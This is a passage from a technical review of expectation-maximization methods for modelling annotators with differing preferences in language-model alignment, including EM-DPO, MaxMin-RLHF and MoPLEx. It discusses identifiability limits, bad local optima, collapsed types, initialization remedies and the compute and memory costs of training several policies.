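The earlier methods did no better at clustering than random assignment, which has an expected score of roughly 28% on UltraFeedback, with four clusters, and 17 or 18% on PERSONA, with twelve. These figures are higher than one in four (25%) and one in twelve (8.3%) because the test sets are small and the score matches clusters to labels in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

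MaxMin-RLHF assigned all 60 simulated users correctly in its own experiment. The most likely explanation for the collapse here is that each ranking was assigned a type separately. MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO instead assign a type to each annotator, and both depend on using all of that person's comparisons together. The test is fair for anonymous data, but it provides little evidence of how the methods perform when annotators have identifiers.

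Single comparisons also limit how accurately a rule can assign types, even if the types are identifiable. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so for any given pair the rule can name at most two types. If K equally common types judge the same pairs, the rule is right at most 2/K of the time, even with perfect models of every type. This limit also affects a synthetic test by Li and colleagues, in which clustering from pairs was no better than guessing with three or four types, and improved with longer rankings. A ranking of four items has 24 possible outcomes, so clustering should improve with length even if pairs identify the types perfectly. Accuracy on pairs was also below the 2/K limit, so training did fail to find the types, but it can fail for reasons other than identifiability.

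On PERSONA the limit is 2/12, or 16.7%, but MoPLEx reached 57.1%, which is more than one choice can reveal about who made it. The prompts or responses must therefore differ between profiles, so that the text itself reveals the profile. MoPLEx can use these differences because its formula includes $Z_c$. In a Bradley-Terry model, responsibilities depend only on the reward gap between the two responses. With $Z_c$, they also depend on how strongly each type's model prefers both responses to generic text from the base model. A type can then specialize in a profile's responses, regardless of which one the annotator preferred.

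This would also explain why adding responses that nobody judged helped. On PERSONA, ranking accuracy rose from 59.6% with 12 responses per prompt to 65.1% with 20 and 76.4% with 26. The larger gain came near 2K = 24, as Li and colleagues' theory would suggest, but the added responses came with no judgements that could have made the types identifiable.

Their ablations on UltraFeedback also make identifiability look less important than the theory implies:

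| Version of MoPLEx | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.0 |
| Bradley-Terry instead of Plackett-Luce | 71.6 |
| No added responses | 70.7 |
| One type instead of four | 65.5 |

Li and colleagues' Bradley-Terry version of MoPLEx scores 11 points higher than MaxMin-RLHF, the best of the earlier mixtures, so most of MoPLEx's lead doesn't come from the ranking model. The version without added responses loses only 4.3 points, even though it has four types and rankings of four responses, well inside the range where the types aren't identifiable according to the bound. Even the single-type version outperforms all three earlier mixtures. Differences in training could account for much of the gap between these versions and the earlier mixtures, but the only detail Li and colleagues give about how they trained the earlier methods is the shared base model.

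The ranking accuracies have another problem. According to the appendix, Li and colleagues use the fitted mixture to assign each test ranking to a type, then score that type's model on the ranking. The responsibilities in their E-step depend on the ranking itself. If they used the same formula at test time, they used each ranking to help choose the model they then tested on it.

This can greatly inflate scores. If four random rankings of four responses are compared with the correct ranking, the one that agrees best orders 75% of the pairs correctly on average, the same as MoPLEx's score on UltraFeedback. For a single pair, at least one of twelve models guessing independently would almost always be right. The earlier mixtures' scores of around 50% on PERSONA are hard to reconcile with this rule, unless their twelve models had stayed nearly identical or Li and colleagues scored them differently.

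The 70.9% clustering accuracy on UltraFeedback doesn't have this problem, because the assignment doesn't use the criterion labels. It is the best evidence that MoPLEx finds real structure. However, the types in this test are scoring criteria, and each ranking contains six linked comparisons. Nobody has yet run the same test with human annotators whose judgements remain grouped by person.

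## Starting points, local optima and collapsed types

Even if only one set of types fits the data best, EM may not find it, because the result depends on the starting point. More data doesn't necessarily fix this.

### Two models for one type

The clearest theory concerns mixtures of normal distributions. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proves that with three or more components, the likelihood can have bad local maxima even when data is unlimited and the components are equally common, spherical, equally wide and far apart. This disproves a conjecture by Srebro. In the counterexample, two of the true centers are fairly close together and the third is much further away. One estimated center settles between the close pair, while the other two both settle near the distant one. EM cannot leave this fit, and its log-likelihood can be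 worse than the best value by any amount.

The same thing can happen with annotators. Suppose three equally common types choose A over B with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and everyone compares A and B 100 times. If EM starts with one model fitted to a 0.9 annotator and two models fitted to 0.1 annotators, it ends with rates of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The 0.7 annotators all join the 0.9 annotators because the other two models fit their choices far worse. The log-likelihood per annotator is then 1.7 below its value at the true rates. With 200 comparisons each, it is 3.9 below, so collecting more comparisons per person makes this local optimum worse.

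Random starts often lead to such traps. Jin and colleagues start each center at a randomly drawn data point and prove that, for some mixtures of $M$ components, EM then fails with probability at least $1 - e^{-cM}$, where $c$ is a constant. The number of restarts needed for these mixtures therefore grows exponentially with $M$. Park and colleagues' ClusterDPO starts in nearly the same way, by first training each policy on one randomly chosen annotator. With $K$ equally common types, $K$ random annotators include one of each type with probability $K!/K^K$, which is 50% for two types, 22% for three, 9% for four and 0.005% for twelve. EM can sometimes recover a missed type because a duplicate model may move over to it, but in the example above the duplicate was too far away.

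Neural reward models don't satisfy these assumptions, since their types differ in size and their data are finite. But the assumptions were meant to make the problem easy, so EM's failure under them suggests, but doesn't prove, that it will also fail in harder cases. A larger network wouldn't remove the bad local optimum, because it comes from how the annotators are divided and remains even if every M-step finds the best possible fit.

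### Starting close enough

In *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014) give conditions under which EM succeeds when it starts near the true parameters. They compare each EM update with an ideal one that uses responsibilities computed from the true parameters. Near those parameters, the two sets of responsibilities are similar, so each iteration shrinks the remaining error by at least a constant factor. With a finite sample, EM ends within statistical error of the maximum-likelihood estimate. The same holds for gradient EM, which takes a single gradient step per M-step.

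Two equally common types that choose A with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 show this behavior when each person makes three comparisons. One EM iteration moves estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.621 and 0.379, which removes about a fifth of the error. Close to the true rates, each iteration removes about 40% of the remaining error.

Balakrishnan and colleagues work out the details for two symmetric normal distributions, a mixture of two regressions, and regression with missing data, but not for Bradley-Terry mixtures. The theory also measures closeness by distance between parameters, which is a poor measure for neural networks because very different weights can produce the same rewards. The practical lesson is to get a rough estimate by another method and then refine it with EM.

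Nguyen and Zhang do this for mixtures of Plackett-Luce models. Their spectral initialization turns each ranking into a list with a 0 or 1 for each pair of items, recording which item came first. A singular value decomposition finds the few directions in which these lists vary most, and k-means groups the rankings along those directions. Within each group, the share of rankings that place $a$ above $b$ estimates the probability that $a$ beats $b$. The log odds of these shares estimate differences in strength, and least squares fits the strengths to those differences.

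This estimate provably converges to the true strengths as the number of rankings grows, if the types are equally common and differ on enough items. The theorem assumes full rankings of a fixed list of items. It also assumes that the types' strengths for some items are independent draws from a normal distribution and that all other items are equally strong. How close EM must start for the refinement to succeed remains an open question. In simulations with 100 items, of which five distinguished the types, the spectral estimates were much better than random guesses, and EM improved them further. The comparison with random guesses covers only the starting estimates, so it doesn't show how much worse EM's final estimates would have been from a random start.

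This method doesn't suit language model data, because annotators rarely judge the same pairs, so most entries in each list would be missing. A close substitute would be to fit a short preference vector for each annotator on shared features, cluster the vectors, and start EM from the clusters. Park and colleagues compute such vectors, and Shashidhar and colleagues cluster them, but neither group uses them to start EM.

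### Identical copies never separate

Mixture DPO has a problem of its own, because the natural start is K copies of the reference policy. Every copy has an implicit reward of zero for every response, so it gives every choice a probability of one half. For an annotator with $m_i$ comparisons,

$$P_k(i) = 2^{-m_i} \quad\text{for every } k, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \gamma_{ik} = \eta_k = \frac1K.$$

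When every responsibility is $1/K$, the M-step gives every policy the same loss, which is the plain DPO loss on the whole dataset divided by $K$. Exact M-steps therefore return $K$ identical policies, the next responsibilities are again $1/K$, and EM ends with $K$ copies of the plain DPO policy. Unequal starting weights wouldn't help, since they multiply each policy's loss by a constant, which doesn't move its minimum. The policies can separate only if the responsibilities differ between annotators.

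This point is usually a saddle. For example, Jin and colleagues find that with two normal distributions centered at −4 and 4, the likelihood has a saddle where both estimates are 0, and its only local maxima are the correct ones. They also prove that gradient EM from a random start almost surely avoids saddles from which the likelihood curves upwards in some direction. This result doesn't cover a start from K identical copies, because that start isn't random.

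Nearly identical copies do separate, but sometimes slowly. Suppose two equally common types choose A with probabilities $0.5 + \Delta$ and $0.5 - \Delta$, everyone compares A and B $m$ times, and the two models currently have rates of $0.5 + \delta$ and $0.5 - \delta$. For small $\delta$, the first model's responsibility for an annotator who chose A $s$ times is about $\frac12 + (2s-m)\delta$. Putting this into the M-step gives new rates of $0.5 \pm g\delta$, where

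$$g = 1 + 4(m-1)\Delta^2.$$

With one comparison per annotator, $g$ is exactly 1 and the difference between the models never grows. If the true rates are 0.7 and 0.3, $g$ is 1.32 for three comparisons, 2.44 for ten and 5.96 for 32. Starting from $\delta = 0.001$, the models get halfway to the true rates in about 17 iterations with three comparisons per annotator, six iterations with ten comparisons, and three iterations with 32 comparisons. EM-DPO's language model experiments used five iterations.

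### How published methods break the tie

The printed EM-DPO algorithm has this flaw. The k-means start that Chidambaram and colleagues used in practice makes the policies differ, because the first M-step then trains each one on different users. They don't say what they clustered, but it may have been the average embedding of each user's preferred answers, as in their k-means baseline.

Such an average depends on which questions a person answered as well as on their taste. In GlobalOpinionQA, each simulated user got 32 random questions, so k-means could partly group users by topic. Averaging the difference between the preferred and rejected embeddings would remove much of this effect. How far EM-DPO moved beyond its starting point is also unclear. Its average accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than that of the k-means baseline on GlobalOpinionQA, but 3 points higher on the personality data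 with choices among three responses.

Chakraborty and colleagues start MaxMin-RLHF from K pretrained reward models but don't say how the models differ. Giving each one a new, randomly initialized output layer would be enough to make them different. If the models were identical, they would all fit each annotator equally well, and software that breaks ties in favor of the first model would assign every annotator to it. The models must therefore have differed in some way at the start of the experiment in which all 60 simulated users ended up in the right cluster.

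Li and colleagues initialize every type in MoPLEx from the base model with equal weights, and don't say what separates the types either. Two sources of randomness probably separate them. Each type has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that usually starts with one random matrix and one matrix of zeros. The zeros make every adapted model identical at first, but the random matrices make their first updates differ. MoPLEx also trains on a random subset of responses at each step, and this subset can differ between types.

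Random batches have a similar effect in ordinary mixture DPO if each policy sees the data in a different order. But the resulting differences between policies needn't be related to taste. For example, one policy may end up slightly better than the others at predicting everyone's preferences.

### How one type takes over

A small general lead grows quickly when each annotator has made many comparisons. Suppose model 1 gives annotators' choices a typical probability of 0.55 and model 2 gives them 0.52, because model 1 has learned a little more about what everyone likes. If the mixture weights start equal, the odds in favor of model 1 after 32 comparisons are $(0.55/0.52)^{32}$, or about six to one. Almost every annotator gets a responsibility of 0.86 for model 1, so its mixture weight also becomes 0.86. Even if neither model changes, the next E-step multiplies the odds by about six again, which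 raises the responsibility to 0.97, and the one after that raises it to 0.995.

An exact M-step would let model 2 catch up, because multiplying its loss by a small weight doesn't move the minimum. But with only a few plain gradient steps, model 2 moves about a sixth as far as model 1 in the first round and falls further behind. EM-DPO's optimizer, RMSprop, removes most of this disadvantage.

With hard assignment, model 1's lead sends all annotators to it, and model 2 gets no data. Whether model 2 recovers depends on how strongly the types disagree. In the 80/20 population, model 1 trains on everyone and chooses A with probability 0.74, so it gives a minority annotator's choices a typical probability of 0.29. Model 2 is still an unchanged copy of the reference policy and gives them 0.5. The minority therefore moves to model 2 in the next E-step, and the types separate.

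If the two groups disagree on only a fifth of the pairs, model 1 gives the minority's choices a typical probability of 0.60, so no annotators leave model 1 and the collapse is permanent. In this population, the minority leaves model 1 only if the groups disagree on more than about 40% of the pairs. Collapse is therefore most likely when annotators agree about most responses, as the groups in MaxMin-RLHF partly did.

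Li and colleagues' results for EM-DPO on PERSONA may show such a collapse. EM-DPO placed 59% of one profile's comparisons in the matching cluster, but only 2% of another's. Overall accuracy was also close to chance, as one would expect if EM had assigned most of the data to a few types.

Li and colleagues also ran every method with three random seeds. On UltraFeedback, EM-DPO's ranking accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.3 points for helpfulness and 7.4 for honesty, but only 0.9 for the overall average. Seeds that did better on one criterion must have done worse on another, so the runs probably reached different solutions of similar overall quality. But three seeds are few, and EM-DPO had to assign each ranking separately in this test. The papers on EM-DPO, MaxMin-RLHF and MoPLEx don't compare ways of choosing starting points, so support for most of the remedies below comes from theory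 and from results on other models.

### Restarts and spare types

The simplest remedy is to run EM from several starts and keep the run with the highest likelihood on annotators held out from training. Each held-out annotator's likelihood has to sum over types, with the mixture weights as the prior. Scoring each annotator only on the best-fitting model would favor runs whose models differ by chance.

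Training compute is proportional to the number of starts. One run of EM-DPO with four policies and five iterations requires 20 rounds of DPO training, so ten starts require 200. An option that takes less compute is to try the starts with linear reward heads on a frozen network, then use the best run's responsibilities to start the full training. Freezing the network lowered accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiments, but a rough grouping may be enough for a starting point.

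Another option is to begin with too many types. Jin and colleagues mention a variant of EM by Dasgupta and Schulman that fits extra centers and then removes the surplus. If there are four equally common types, four randomly chosen annotators include all four types 9% of the time, eight annotators 62%, and twelve 87%. Training twelve policies takes three times as much compute as training four, until the surplus is removed.

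Some evidence suggests that extra types do little harm. Using twelve demographic profiles in PERSONA, Li and colleagues got ranking accuracies of 65.2% with four types, 69.6% with eight, 76.4% with twelve and 76.7% with sixteen. Part of the rise may come from having more models to choose from. Li and colleagues didn't remove any types after training.

### Starting from a guess about each annotator

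Chidambaram and colleagues suggest setting the initial responsibilities from annotators' demographics or a language model's guesses, but haven't tried either. Even inaccurate guesses can save iterations. Suppose an attribute such as age group matches the type of 60% of annotators, and the true rates are 0.7 and 0.3. The first M-step then gives rates of 0.54 and 0.46. If 1,500 annotators each made three comparisons, splitting them at random would typically give about 0.51 and 0.49. By the growth formula, the demographic start saves five or six iterations with three comparisons per annotator, and about two with ten.

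Both kinds of guess take little computation compared with training. Guessing from demographics requires data that many projects don't collect, while guessing with a language model requires only one pass over each annotator's choices. The main risk is that the starting point can determine which types EM finds. If annotators differ both by age and by how much detail they like, a two-type mixture may have a local maximum for each division. Starting from age groups could then lead EM to the age division even if the division by detail fits better. Including a few random starts would help detect this.

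### Softer assignments and shorter M-steps

*Tempering* weakens the evidence in the E-step by raising the likelihood to a power $\tau$ below 1:

$$\gamma_{ik} \propto \eta_k\, P_k(i)^{\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, the early lead in the example above gives model 1 a responsibility of 0.59 instead of 0.86. Tempering adds negligible computation, but it slows useful separation because the growth factor becomes $\tau g$. If $\tau g$ is below 1, the types merge. With true rates of 0.7 and 0.3, avoiding this requires $\tau$ to exceed 0.76 for three comparisons per annotator, 0.41 for ten and 0.17 for 32. A wrong $\beta$ in EM-DPO's E-step merges types for the same reason. Tempering should therefore be temporary, with $\tau$ rising to 1 during training. As $\tau$ passes the critical value, the models begin to separate along the direction in which annotators differ most, so the result depends less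 on the starting point.

An entropy term like the one in MiCRo keeps the mixture weights from becoming too unequal. Fixing all the weights at $1/K$ is stricter and would stop the lead in the example from compounding, leaving the odds at six to one. Neither adds noticeable computation, but both push small types towards equal size, which is a drawback when the goal is to find a minority. With Kim and colleagues' leaky M-step, even a model that loses all its annotators can keep learning.

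Short M-steps keep early mistakes from becoming permanent. Suppose a policy trains for so long on its first group of annotators that it memorizes their choices, typically giving each choice a probability of 0.6 where the other policy gives 0.5. After 32 comparisons by one of these annotators, the odds that the annotator belongs to the first policy are over 300 to one, whatever their real type is. If training stops when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.50, the odds are less than two to one, and later E-steps can still reassign the annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues use one training epoch per M-step but don't test other lengths.

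Partial M-steps separate the types more slowly. If each M-step goes only a fifth of the way to its optimum, the growth factor for ten comparisons per annotator falls from 2.44 to 1.29, and getting halfway to the true rates takes about 18 iterations instead of six. A developer could allow longer M-steps by computing each annotator's responsibilities only from comparisons on which the policies haven't trained. Memorized choices would then no longer count as evidence about an annotator's type, but the E-step would have fewer comparisons to use.

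## Computing and memory cost with language models

The method already takes a lot of computation, because K models score the data in every E-step and, with soft assignment, all K then train on it. Restarts and spare types multiply that computation.

### Counting passes

In a forward pass, one model reads a prompt with one response and returns the response's log-probability. A comparison has two responses, so an E-step over $n$ comparisons takes $2nK$ forward passes. Applying Bayes' rule then takes almost no time. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute its $2n$ log-probabilities once, store them, and remove the policy from memory. For EM-DPO's 48,000 comparisons, the stored values take up less than half a megabyte.

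A training pass also runs backward through the model to compute the gradient, and costs about as much as three forward passes. If each M-step is one epoch, hard assignment trains on each comparison once in total, which takes $2n$ training passes however many types there are. Soft assignment trains all K models on every comparison, which takes $2nK$. A responsibility of 0.001 shrinks a comparison's gradient but not the work of computing it. Measured in forward passes, one iteration costs

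$$\text{hard: } 2nK + 6n, \qquad\qquad \text{soft: } 2nK + 6nK = 8nK.$$

With four types, the comparison is $14n$ against $32n$, and with twelve types it is $30n$ against $96n$. One epoch of plain DPO takes $8n$, including the reference policy, so five soft iterations with four types take about 20 times as much compute.

Dropping small responsibilities removes most of the difference in compute between soft and hard assignment. Suppose that after a few rounds 80% of annotators have only one type with a responsibility above 0.05, and the other 20% have two. If the M-step skips everything below 0.05, each response needs 1.2 training passes on average instead of four, and the compute per iteration falls from $32n$ to $15.2n$. The remaining responsibilities must then be rescaled to sum to one. EM's lower bound still holds, but for each annotator it is below the log-likelihood by $-\log s$, where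 $s$ is the share of responsibility kept. This gap is about 0.05 if the M-step dropped 5%. The likelihood can therefore fall in a round, but by no more than the sum of these gaps. In the first rounds, most responsibilities are near $1/K$, so there is little to drop.

With all K models in memory, the E-step can add almost no computation if it runs on each small batch just before training, as in the method of Bohne and colleagues, because the training pass needs the same log-probabilities. This is harder when types belong to annotators, because the responsibilities depend on all of an annotator's comparisons. If an annotator made 32 comparisons and there are four policies, a developer would have to score 64 responses under each policy, 256 scorings in total, before computing any gradient.

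The E-step takes a larger share of the compute when the M-step is short. It accounts for a quarter of a soft iteration's compute when the M-step is a full epoch, but more than 60% when the M-step covers only a fifth of the data. Scoring only a sample of each annotator's comparisons would reduce the E-step's compute but leave the types less certain.

### EM-DPO on eight GPUs

Chidambaram and colleagues ran EM-DPO on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They report that one run of DPO took about 15 minutes, but not whether a run covers one policy or all four. With five EM iterations, the two readings give very different totals:

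| Meaning of "one run" | Runs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four policies, one iteration | 5 | 1 h 15 min | 10 |
| One policy, one iteration | 20 | 5 h | 40 |

If the 15 minutes leave out the E-step, both totals could be up to a third higher.

The listed batch size of 4 hints at the larger total but doesn't settle the question. If that is the batch across all GPUs, one epoch is 12,000 updates per policy. Finishing in 15 minutes would then take about 13 updates a second for one policy, which is already fast for a model with 7 billion parameters, and 53 a second for four. But if each GPU had its own batch of 4, the rates would be only 1.7 and 6.7 updates a second, and either reading would be possible.

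Merging the four policies into a single fair one probably took longer than training them. Chidambaram and colleagues report about an hour for generating and scoring responses, then 15 minutes for each round of training and evaluation. With the 20 rounds in their settings, the total is about six hours, or 48 GPU-hours, even with the lightweight version of their merging algorithm.

### Four policies in memory

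In a common mixed-precision setup, training with RMSprop takes 12 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for the optimizer's running average. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 84 GB, plus memory for the intermediate results of each forward pass. AdamW stores a second running average, which raises the 84 GB to 112 GB.

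Low-rank (LoRA) adapters like MoPLEx's avoid most of this because the base model stays frozen. In MoPLEx, four adapters add 13.5% to the base model's parameters and twelve add 40.5%. The table applies the 13.5% figure to a 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Four full policies | Four adapters on one base |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 28 billion | 0.95 billion |
| Memory for training | 336 GB | 25 GB |
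| Memory for the weights when serving | 56 GB | 16 GB |

The adapter estimate is probably high, since adapters of the same rank make up a smaller share of a larger model. The base model with its adapters switched off also serves as the reference policy, which therefore needs no extra memory.

EM-DPO's GPU memory use doesn't have to grow with the number of types, although Chidambaram and colleagues say that its memory use grows linearly. The policies can train one after another while the idle ones stay on disk, and the E-step can also load them one by one. Four full policies then need 84 GB of GPU memory instead of 336 GB, but loading and saving the models takes extra time.

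Adapters save much less computation than memory. Every type still needs its own pass through the whole network, because its adapter changes what each layer computes. The backward pass takes less computation because the frozen weights need no gradients, which reduces a soft iteration from the equivalent of about $8nK$ forward passes to $6nK$.

### Heads on a shared network

Sharing the network itself also saves computation. If the types differ only in their last layer, one pass through the network serves all of them:

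| Design, with soft assignment | Forward passes per E-step | Training passes per M-step |
|---|---|---|
| K separate models | $2nK$ | $2nK$ |
| K adapters on a frozen base | $2nK$ | $2nK$, each about a third cheaper |
| K heads on a trained network | $2n$ | $2n$ |
| K heads on a frozen network | $2n$ once, then none | none through the network |

A reward head for a 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 weights, one for each number in the network's output. A policy head is much larger because it scores every token in the vocabulary. In Mistral 7B, it has over 100 million weights, or about 2% of the model.

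The only direct comparison of heads with separate models is in Bohne and colleagues' small film-review experiment. Three separate copies of GPT-2 used more memory and computation than three heads on one copy, but scored only 0.010 higher for sentiment and 0.024 higher for informativeness, and probably slightly lower for grammar. The two versions may have trained for different lengths of time, since the main text gives three epochs for the heads and one for the copies, while the appendix gives three for the copies. Bohne and colleagues report no hardware or running times.

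MiCRo, which trains linear heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, needs the least computing and memory of these designs. HelpSteer2 supplied 23,500 training comparisons, so a developer could run the network 47,000 times, once per response, store the outputs in about 300 MB, and train everything else on them. However, the heads can use only what the frozen network already represents. They also don't write responses, so a developer still has to train policies against them or use them to choose among responses from an existing policy.

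### MoPLEx's shortcut for long rankings

MoPLEx needs additional computation because it lengthens every ranking. With 12 types and 26 responses per prompt, an exact calculation takes 312 forward passes per prompt, compared with 24 for the original pair. Li and colleagues compute the score exactly for only a few randomly chosen responses, called *anchors*, and estimate the rest.

The estimate uses the input embedding $h(x,y)$, the list of vectors that represents the tokens before the first layer. For an anchor $y_0$, the method computes the score $r(x,y_0)$ and, with a backward pass, how the score would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. It then treats the score as a straight line in the embedding:

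$$r(x,y) \approx r(x,y_0) + \big\langle \nabla_h r(x,y_0),\; h(x,y) - h(x,y_0) \big\rangle.$$

Looking up another response's embedding and taking this inner product takes almost no compute compared with running the network. With several anchors, the method averages their predictions of the response's score. The estimated scores enter the ranking probability as constants, so each step trains the model only through the anchors.

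The formula compares embeddings position by position, so one extra word at the start of a response shifts every later token and can make two nearly identical responses look far apart. If two responses differ in length, the formula leaves out the extra tokens at the end of the longer one.

Li and colleagues checked the approximation on 50 examples from UltraFeedback, using three models with 0.6 to 34 billion parameters. The error they describe as below 5% is the squared relative error. When the embeddings differed by 20% to 25%, the largest distance they report, the squared error was 4.0% to 4.8%, which corresponds to a typical error of 20% to 22% in the score itself. For embeddings within 5% of each other, the typical error was about 3%. On HelpSteer2, with five models, the squared error reached 5.4%. The approximation wasn't consistently more accurate for larger models.

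Errors of this size seem to do little harm to the final ranking. Replacing the approximation with exact scores doubled the memory needed but raised MoPLEx's ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback only from 75.0% to 75.6%.

The largest savings come with two anchors. On PERSONA, Li and colleagues report that training with two anchors took half the running time and a third of the memory of exact training on equally long rankings, with comparable performance. But in their ablation with 26 responses per prompt, accuracy was 63.8% with two anchors, 72.4% with four and 76.4% with six. Part of that gain may come from training on more responses at each step, not from better estimates. Six anchors also save less. The best exact run, which used 20 responses per prompt, took 1.6 times as much running time and 1.9 times as much memory as the run with six anchors and 32 responses. The exact run computed 3.3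 times as many exact scores, so gradient calculations and other overhead must use up much of the expected saving in time.

These savings are relative to exact training on long rankings, which ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU when rankings had more than 20 responses. Compared with training on the original pairs, MoPLEx with six anchors computes exact scores for three times as many responses. It also has to generate the added responses. For PERSONA, this took 1.3 hours on a single A6000 GPU, followed by 7.2 hours of training.

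The check on a 34-billion-parameter model shows only that the formula predicts individual scores about as well at that size. Li and colleagues trained the mixture itself on Qwen-3-0.6B, so they haven't shown that EM with estimated scores works on a larger model.

### Serving K policies

Once each user has a type, generating a response takes no more compute than with a single model, because only one policy has to run. Assigning a new user to a type from five comparisons takes only $10K$ forward passes. If all new users judge the same pairs, the system can compute the scores in advance.

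Serving gets more expensive when the system combines policies. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, multiply the policies' probabilities, each raised to a power $\lambda_k$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

They prove that this product is the best policy for the weighted sum of the types' normalized rewards, and they choose the weights to protect the worst-off type without retraining any policy. This avoids the reinforcement learning that MaxMin-RLHF needs. However, generating from the product requires running all K policies for every token, so with four policies of equal size, each response takes about four times as much computation. Picking one policy at random for each response, using fixed weights, takes less computation, and one version of Chidambaram and colleagues' merging method allows this. All K policies stay available, but only one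 runs. Chidambaram and colleagues' retrained single policy needs the fewest resources to serve, after the six hours of merging.

For mixtures with a gating network, Bohne and colleagues suggest running only the few policies with the largest weights for each prompt. They also suggest training only the gate and keeping existing specialist models fixed. The policies' log-probabilities then never change, so $2nK$ forward passes are enough for the whole training run.

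### The largest runs

The largest published EM run with K language-model policies appears to be in EM-DPO, which used four types on Mistral 7B. MoPLEx, from 2026, used more types but a model less than a tenth of that size. Shen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in one version of MiCRo, but trained only small heads and a router, without EM. Cao and colleagues ran RE-PO on Llama 3 8B, but with only one policy. RE-PO uses the same two log-probabilities for the observed and reversed labels, so an epoch takes little more computation than one of plain DPO.

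Compute alone probably doesn't explain the lack of larger runs. If EM-DPO's figures scale in proportion to model size, training four types on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 100 to 400 H100-hours. Training all four full policies at once would require about 3.4 TB of GPU memory, but training four adapters on one base model would require about 250 GB, which fits on the same eight GPUs with room for intermediate results.
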